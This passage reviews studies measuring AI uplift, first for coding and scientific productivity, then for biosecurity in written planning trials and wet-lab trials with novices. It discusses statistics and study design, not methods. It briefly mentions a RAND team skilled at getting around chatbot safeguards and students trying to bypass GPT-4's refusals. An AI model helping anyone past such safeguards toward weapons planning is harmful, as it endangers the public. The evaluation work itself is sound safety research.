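Barely useful code is harder to value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa argues that even this code must be worth something, because if people choose to write it with less than a 25-fold speedup, they must consider it at least 4% as valuable as core code that would take equally long by hand. This assumes they choose sensibly, and Kwa concedes that people may write code with AI partly because it is fun.

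Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, takes these problems more seriously. Rush estimates that the eightfold increase shrinks to something like 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains after correcting for that has very little value. Kwa's basic formula would then give about 1.6 times as much research output, instead of 2.8. Rush also objects to drawing such a large conclusion from a single metric.

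A 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would speed up AI progress by a factor of less than 2.8, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress grows with researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, which would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its research.

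### Where the saved hours go

METR's formulas assume that the length of the working day is fixed, but people can also use the time they save to work less. The engineer in the first example could finish what used to be a day's work in six hours and go home two hours early. The employer would get no extra work, but a trial that timed each task would measure the same saving as if the engineer had stayed.

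Denmark has unusually good data on what happened to the time saved in the early years of chatbots. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, and linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours. Average time savings were about 3%. The researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again found no effect two years after the launch of ChatGPT and ruled out effects above 2%.

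A 3% saving in a 40-hour week is 72 minutes. Anthropic estimates that an average conversation with Claude saves the same amount, 80% of 90 minutes. The two results are therefore compatible if people use AI for only a small part of their work, and large savings per task are a poor guide to savings over the whole week.

Workers' recorded hours did not fall with the time they saved. They may have produced more or taken longer breaks, but payroll records cannot show which. If they did produce more, they received hardly any of the benefit in pay.

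Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4% of the workers, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. Humlum and Vestergaard mention teachers who use chatbots to detect homework written with AI. When a student saves time on an essay, a teacher can therefore end up spending more time checking it, and a study of students alone would not measure that extra time.

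The Danish records end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. They are good evidence that large time savings on single tasks need not show up in pay or hours, but weak evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

### Bottlenecks in science

Scientists report much larger savings than the Danish workers. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom and found an average saving of just under seven hours a week. This average covers only the roughly three-quarters who reported a net saving, as Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out. If the rest saved nothing, the average across everyone is closer to five hours. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

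Most of the saved time went back into research. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, reports that almost 30% of it went to producing more output, about 20% to experiments and data collection, and about 20% to harder questions.

Scientists also spent some of the saved time checking what the AI had produced. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is over an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that they followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, for example to have it checked or revised.

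Saving scientists time on thinking does not shorten the time cells take to grow. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. They most often named physical experiments and data collection as their biggest constraint (24%). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Sina illustrates the problem with a laboratory that has ten promising ideas a month and can test eight. AI raises the number of ideas to 100 but the number of tests only to ten. The time savings factor for generating ideas is about ten, but the laboratory completes 25% more tests. This is close to the case of fixed proportions in Cunningham's table, where speeding up one kind of work soon stops helping because the other kinds limit output.

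The laboratory could still gain more than 25% if it used the longer list to pick better ideas, but it is unclear whether scientists can do this. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. A growing backlog could therefore mean that scientists have more good ideas than they can test, or that AI has made mediocre ideas very easy to produce.

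The bottleneck also differs between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it works. So a biologist and a mathematician who each save seven hours a week may see very different gains in results.

AI may affect which questions scientists ask. Most of the scientists said it had made research agendas broader and more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. This could be another case of task substitution. AI helps most where data are plentiful and results are easy to check, so scientists who move toward such questions would report growing time savings even if their discoveries became less important.

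### Looking for the gains in national statistics

Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that low-value tasks partly explain why people report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. Another possible explanation is that economic statistics leave out much of what AI does.

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that official figures will record AI's effects poorly and late. Around May 2025, only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it, and household use of a free service adds nothing to measured consumption. When companies buy AI, surveys usually group the purchase with other software. If an AI service improves while its price stays the same, statisticians may not count the improvement.

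These explanations have opposite implications for the value of saved time, and researchers can't tell from total output how much each one contributes. Coyle and Poquiz propose that labour force surveys collect more detail on people's tasks, how long they spend on each and which technologies they use. If researchers knew how people divided their time before and after adopting AI, they could work out how easily the faster work replaces other work. Cunningham shows that this would be enough to estimate the gain in output, if people divide their time sensibly.

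## Biosecurity studies scored on answers and written plans

Researchers can't directly test whether AI lets more people carry out a biological attack, so they ask people with AI and people with internet search alone to answer biology questions or write a plan. Experts then grade the results. These studies can show whether AI makes the answers more accurate or complete, or the plans more workable in the experts' judgment, but not whether anyone could carry out the plans.

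### RAND's planning exercise

In one of the first such studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers at RAND acted as groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and a chatbot from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

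Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, with four judging biology and four judging operations. Plans written with AI averaged 3.30 overall and plans written without it averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published team scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit. No plan reached the part of the scale labelled "satisfactory".

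Who was on the team seemed to matter more than AI. Two extra teams had a chatbot but little knowledge of biology, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. Another extra team, skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24, but fewer experts graded its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's good biology score mainly to careful reading of published papers, not to AI.

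One team said that its chatbot "just saves time" and that it offered nothing beyond the published literature. Others said that refusals and fact-checking slowed them down. The scores can't show either effect separately because the study capped the hours and graded only the final plan.

### OpenAI's five measures

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five research tasks, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

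| Outcome measure | Effect of GPT-4 on biologists | Effect of GPT-4 on students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (key steps included, out of 10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (necessary details included, out of 10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (new approaches, out of 10) | No clear gain; low scores in both arms | No clear gain; low scores in both arms |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
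| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The gain in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome tested. OpenAI argues that the usual significance tests are poorly suited to this purpose, because they mainly guard against false alarms, and missing a real danger could be much more harmful.

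The gain in completeness may be partly because chatbots write long, detailed answers, while people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find.

Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish within the five-hour session, so unfinished sessions can hardly have distorted the comparison. The similar times with and without GPT-4 make it less likely that people with GPT-4 were more accurate only because they worked longer. But they don't rule out that GPT-4 could save time, because participants chose when to stop and students spent some time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards.

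### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

In its May 2025 system card, a document describing how it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet and averaged 25% of the available points. Groups that also had Claude without its safeguards averaged 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, or 1.70 and 2.53 times the control score.

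Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was close enough to 2.8 that the company could not rule out that risk, so it released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Such ratios depend heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the acceptable level. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4, so the trial could not have reached the upper threshold of 5.

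Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents this trial as an update to RAND's result because models had improved greatly since 2023. But the two studies also differed in their scoring, and RAND's teams had to deal with refusals. Anthropic's comparison of its own models is better evidence of a trend, although the groups were small. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under the updated scoring rules, lower than either of the newer models.

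The RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies all limited participants' time, but none made time the main outcome. A plan's danger depends more on whether it would work than on how quickly it was written. Real attackers could also take months, so saving an afternoon of writing would hardly change what they can do. An open-ended plan also has no natural point at which it is finished.

### Points and fatal errors

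Every participant in Anthropic's 2025 trial made at least one critical error, a mistake that would make the plan fail. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean a plan has a 63% chance of working.

Suppose a plan has ten parts, each worth 10 points, and every part has to work:

| | Written without AI | Written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each of the first nine parts | 5 | 8 |
| Points for the tenth part, which contains a fatal error | 0 | 0 |
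| Total out of 100 | 45 | 72 |
| Fatal errors | 1 | 1 |

AI raises the score by 60%, but the plan still fails. A plainer plan with 6 points for every part and no fatal error would score only 60, even though it is the only one of the three that might work.

RAND reduced this problem by combining the biology and operations scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root. One team that scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology got a combined score of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88. In OpenAI's trial, people who missed an early step received no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

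Graders can also count the fatal errors, as they did in an Anthropic trial described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a virology protocol. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical errors, each of which would guarantee failure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocols had two. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

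A plan with fewer fatal errors is more dangerous only if its author can find and fix the ones that remain. If the author has an even chance of fixing each error, a plan with seven has a 0.8% chance of working and a plan with four has a 6% chance, eight times as high. In practice, some errors are obvious at the first attempt and others go unnoticed for months, but a simple count gives them equal weight.

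Small differences in the number of critical errors may also mean little. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than those written with the newer Opus 4.6. But people in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and each model had only ten users.

### Novices with several models

In a February 2026 study, Zhang and other researchers from Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave novices more time and a choice of models. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a science background answered questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had a technical background, and most did one longer computing task, either with or without AI.

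AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a rise of about 3.4-fold. The study's best-known figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, accuracy rose fourfold, from 10.4% to 41.3%.

Participants had up to 90 minutes for each question on that test, six hours for some written problems and 13 hours for the longest task. Every 30 minutes they recorded their best answer so far. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since last recording an answer.

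These repeated answers help to distinguish an AI tool that makes people learn faster from one that lets them reach a higher score. The table shows two invented tools that look identical after 30 minutes:

| Average score after | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Tool that speeds up learning | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Tool that raises the ceiling | 25% | 35% | 45% |

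By 90 minutes, people without AI have caught up with users of the first tool but not with users of the second. A time savings factor can't be calculated for a score of 45%, because people without AI never reach it.

In Zhang's results, scores with AI kept rising on most task sets, while scores without it hardly moved. This is good evidence that AI did more than save people a few minutes of searching, but it doesn't show what novices could learn in a year without AI.

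The scoring could also hide slow progress. On several tests, an answer counted as correct only if the participant selected every right option and no wrong ones, so someone who went from two mistakes to one would still score zero. Zhang also counted how many selections each person would have to change to be correct. People with AI needed fewer changes at every point measured.

The exception was the 13-hour virology task. People scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, which was not a significant difference. Everyone had received the key published paper at the start, and Zhang suggests that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the information.

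### Comparing novices with experts

Outscoring other novices may not mean much if everyone does badly, so Zhang compared the novices with experts who could use the internet but not AI. Four of the tests had this expert baseline, and novices with AI did better on three. They scored 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0% for experts, and 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2%. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

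But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Novices with AI can evidently give better answers than experts who have less time. It is unknown whether they would still do so if the experts had equal time.

AI often did better alone than novices did with its help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. The measured uplift therefore depends partly on how well people use AI, and could grow with practice even if the models stayed the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with AI did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. That result is less reliable because a few participants found the test's questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

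### Do written scores predict danger?

Written scores matter mainly because an attacker needs a workable plan. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and Anthropic argues that AI can guide people to what is reliable and help them when they get stuck. If poor planning holds some attackers back, better plans would let more of them succeed.

The main reason for doubt is that planning may not be what holds attackers back. OpenAI found that detailed and dangerous instructions were already easy to find online, yet biological attacks are very rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that records 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, or roughly 0.02%. Attackers may lack laboratories or hands-on skill, or may prefer other weapons. But most of those years came before capable chatbots, so the record is weak evidence of what happens when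 planning help becomes much better.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between such test results and an estimate of actual risk. A high score is a good reason to run harder tests or add safeguards, as Anthropic did, but it is weak evidence that someone could carry out an attack. Low scores are no easier to interpret. A small study that finds no uplift with a chatbot that often refuses to help, for example, is weak evidence of safety. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive, because both studies had limitations.

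Companies now focus more on experts, for whom saving time matters more because they could do much of the work without AI. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company treats its Mythos 5 model as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, though it found the judgment about new weapons much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 focuses on whether AI can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which also calls for larger studies with people.

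The evidence on how much time experts save is still mostly opinion. Anthropic asked specialists who tested Mythos Preview to rate its help from 0 to 4. The description of level 2 included saving an expert meaningful time, while levels 3 and 4 meant help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2. The specialists said the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but their ratings did not come from timed work with and without AI. One specialist also said the model had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure. An expert who followed such advice could lose more time than the model had saved on reading.

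## Biosecurity studies in the laboratory

Someone with a good written plan may still be unable to carry it out, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. An example is recognizing unhealthy cells by sight. Only a wet-lab study can show whether AI helps novices with this kind of knowledge. The largest public study of this type is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

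### The Active Site trial

The 153 novices worked in the laboratory five days a week for eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, although half came from biological fields. The rules barred them from studying the tasks at home.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The primary outcome was completing the whole core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The virus could not replicate by itself, which made it safer to work with.

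Participants received no laboratory training except in safety. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI companies' models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5 came out about six weeks into the trial, so participants did most of the work with older models.

To keep the assessment blind, two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two arms together before other staff tested them.

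| Task | AI arm (77 people) | Control arm (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

AI made no significant difference to the core sequence (P = 0.759). The largest gap on a single task was in cell culture, which fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only evidence that AI helped. The more usual two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.1 for cell culture.

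Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance rule, usually by coming to at least 35 of the 39 four-hour sessions, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the control arm (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the one that includes all participants, because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment. The bias is probably small, since the rule excluded 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other, and two people in each excluded group had succeeded.

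### Too few successes

There were only nine successes on the core sequence, too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

The same few people also tended to succeed across tasks. If success at molecular cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each arm would have managed both, but four did in the AI arm and five in the control arm. The trial seems to have included a few unusually able novices, and the result for the core sequence depended heavily on how many of them were in each arm.

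Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed in the control arm, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control rate.

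The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in ability between people and pulls the estimate for each task towards the average of all the tasks, which steadies the estimates for tasks with few successes. It estimated the effect of AI on the core sequence at 1.32-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" laboratory task of this kind, it estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

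The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The estimate also depends heavily on the easier tasks, because 217 of the 279 successes in the trial were in micropipetting or cell culture. A 1.42-fold gain is a reasonable best guess for general laboratory work with mid-2025 AI, but it may not hold for the hardest steps, which matter most for misuse.

### What forecasters expected

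The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Completion of the core sequence | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
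| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual completion rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But their forecasts imply only a 1.3-fold improvement from AI, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply a twofold improvement. So the virologists overestimated the novices' skill more than the effect of AI. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

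Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median risk estimate for that case was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in novices' success rate in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on motives, materials and other factors the trial did not test.

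### Six days sooner at one task

Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than those in the control arm (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. The six days are a difference in restricted mean survival time, which counts people who never succeeded as taking until the deadline, so the figure combines faster success with more frequent success. About 14 more people per 100 succeeded with AI. If those extra people succeeded 15 days before the deadline, they would account for about two of the six days even if AI sped up nobody else.

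The dates also depended on what else participants were doing, since they could work on several tasks in parallel, and on when staff released each task during the eight weeks. Someone who spent a week on cloning would finish cell culture later without being any slower at it. Hong and colleagues therefore treat these times as a proxy for how efficiently people managed their whole workflow. Calculating a time savings factor for cell culture would require a record of the hours each person spent on it.

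The researchers found no significant difference in time for the core sequence or the other tasks. So few people finished the core sequence that a difference there would have been almost impossible to detect. If 6% of people finish ten days before the deadline, they lower the average for the whole arm by only 0.6 days. If AI let the same people finish 20 days early, the average would drop by another 0.6 days.

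The AI arm was faster at one early step, placing its first orders for materials, but the two arms ordered the correct materials at similar rates. In molecular cloning, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. A study that timed only the ordering step would have found a time saving, although a novice can lose days of work to a wrong order before anyone notices the mistake.

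### Milestones and smaller steps

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more from how far everyone got. Hong and colleagues had registered milestones for the trial in advance, and these gave some evidence of this kind. More people reached the milestone with AI in every task except virus production, where slightly fewer did. But the milestones came late in each task, so they didn't show whether someone who missed one had made good early progress or had barely begun.

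Hong and colleagues then divided every task except micropipetting into smaller steps, 22 in all, and counted how many people completed each one. The AI arm did better at 21 of them, all but the final step of molecular cloning. In its own summary, Active Site instead counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead at 16.

A score of 21 out of 22 looks overwhelming, but the steps are not separate tests, because people have to complete one before they reach the next. Suppose AI helps more people begin a task and has no effect after that. In both arms, 80% of the people who complete one step go on to complete the next:

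| Out of 100 people in each arm | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the task | 70 | 60 |
| Complete step 1 | 56 | 48 |
| Complete step 2 | 45 | 38 |
| Complete step 3 | 36 | 31 |

The AI arm is ahead in every row, even though AI only helped people start the tasks. Much of the real advantage may have come about in the same way, since more people in the AI arm started each task.

The researchers also fitted a model that counts only the furthest step each person reached, which avoids counting the same advantage repeatedly. Under this model, the probability that AI helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is moderately good evidence of a benefit, though much weaker than 21 out of 22 suggests.

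People who get further might also finish if they had more time. Hong and colleagues consider this likely, and a real attacker would not have to stop after 156 hours. But in molecular cloning the AI arm was ahead until the last step and then fell behind, so an early lead does not always turn into success.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Before the trial, AI models already outscored experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons this did not make novices much more successful. Written tests may miss the physical side of the work, which is hard to learn from text. Novices may also get less help from the models than skilled users would.

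Some of the participants' behaviour fits these explanations. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. In the AI arm, 40% of people never uploaded a photograph to a model. However, greater use of AI was not associated with greater success at cell culture, so more prompting alone would probably not have solved the problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

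*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 6, 2026) points to a simpler cause, that the models were often wrong. It reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' AI transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The researchers began with the part of molecular cloning that people can do entirely on a computer, choosing the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them.

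In the original data, 56 people in the AI arm had ordered the correct fragments. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the physical work looked like the main obstacle. But many of these people had ordered several fragments, and the original coding counted an order as correct if the right ones were among them. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out which fragments each person had actually used in their last attempt:

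| AI arm, molecular cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Ordered any materials | 60 |
| Used the correct fragments in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who ordered materials, 31 made a last attempt that could not have worked, however skilful they were. Some of them may have misunderstood or ignored good advice, so this figure is not the rate of wrong advice, but the transcripts show that incorrect advice was frequent. Among the 29 people whose choices could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied a success rate of 21% (12 of 56).

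The reanalysis also weakens the earlier finding that participants in the two arms ordered correct materials equally often. Someone who ordered most of the inventory would have counted as correct, so the measure could not show whether AI helped people choose the right materials.

If all 60 people had used the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the AI arm would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. The estimate is optimistic, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, correcting the advice could have turned a slight disadvantage into a substantial uplift without any change in manual skill.

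Hands-on work remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with workable choices failed. In the control arm, 14 people succeeded without any AI. Researchers would need the same notebook counts for the control arm to find out whether the models' advice was worse than what people found by searching.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The dispute about the trial is partly about what tacit knowledge includes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use the term both for simple manual techniques and for an expert's ability to work out why a new experiment has failed. They estimate that a novice can learn basic techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse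 need only the basic skills.

The cell culture results support part of this argument. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the control arm succeeded without a teacher or AI. Virus production was much harder than expected, so the trial does not show that novices can quickly learn everything they need.

Jia and colleagues also offer less convincing evidence. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of high-school students take part in a competition to engineer organisms. This shows that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of these students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, and a novice working alone may have none of these.

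The distinction also helps to explain where AI might be useful. A chatbot can explain a documented technique, but people still need practice to perform it. Expert judgment is harder to learn, but people can sometimes put it into words, so a model could in principle supply it. Current models seem weaker at this kind of judgment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models reason about and modify laboratory protocols, found that they did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when a task depended on an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work.

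### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, illustrates how much the choice of outcome can matter. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could start again once.

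| Outcome | AI arm (5 people) | Control arm (5 people) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The same ten people therefore give an uplift of 3, 1.33 or 1.5, depending on the row. In the last two rows, the arms differ by one person. One person in each arm finished every step but did not have the protein in their sample, so completing a procedure is itself an imperfect proxy for making the product.

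The completion rates are weak evidence of what a novice could do alone, because experts helped anyone who was stuck. The observations of how people used AI are more informative. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Even correct advice can slow down novices if they cannot tell which parts of it matter. The o1 model seemed to avoid the red button problem, but users reported that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

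The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, since AI has little room to help when most people succeed without it. The core sequence in the Active Site trial was such a task: only 6.6% of the control arm completed it, and the trial would easily have detected a rise to 50%. But the power calculations show that a task this hard also makes a modest effect very hard to detect.

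They also recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments and letting everyone attempt each one, including people who failed the previous segment. In the Active Site trial, people who had not succeeded at cell culture could not attempt virus production, so the trial produced no evidence about how they would have done. Independent segments would provide that evidence, although the results would then measure separate skills instead of the ability to complete the whole sequence.

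### Newer models, but no newer trial

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The older models also performed much worse on poorly written prompts, which novices are especially likely to write. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

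That seems likely, but avoiding known mistakes does not make a model reliable in general. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Models could usually handle the individual operations but often failed to combine them into a working plan. The failed plans tended to look complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could spot the errors.

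The benchmark is probably harder than the trial, in which Active Site simplified the cloning task. A model could therefore fail most of the benchmark and still give good advice on the trial's task, as Rodriguez and colleagues found.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer than exam questions to the problems a novice faces at the bench. But the test involves no novices, so it cannot measure whether people would photograph the right thing, ask a useful question or follow the answer correctly.

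The forecasters did not expect a large change. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted a median completion rate of 7% in the AI arm if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many participants had worked with the wrong fragments, so the figures may be too low.

A shortage of staff is a bigger obstacle to repeating the trial than money. Setting up the first trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR, who puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

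### Novices or experts

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist already has most of the skills needed, so AI may have to remove only one or two obstacles. Suppose 0.1% of 10,000 novices can complete a task, and 20% of 100 trained people can. If AI doubles both rates, 10 more novices and 20 more trained people can complete it. The risk ratio is 2 in both groups, but the much smaller trained group adds twice as many capable people. The trained people may also be able to do more harm.

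The METR article accepts that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. It defends the choice partly because the trial settled an old disagreement about what novices can manage without AI. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, readers will know the baseline. Novices also greatly outnumber experts, so even a small change in their completion rate could matter.

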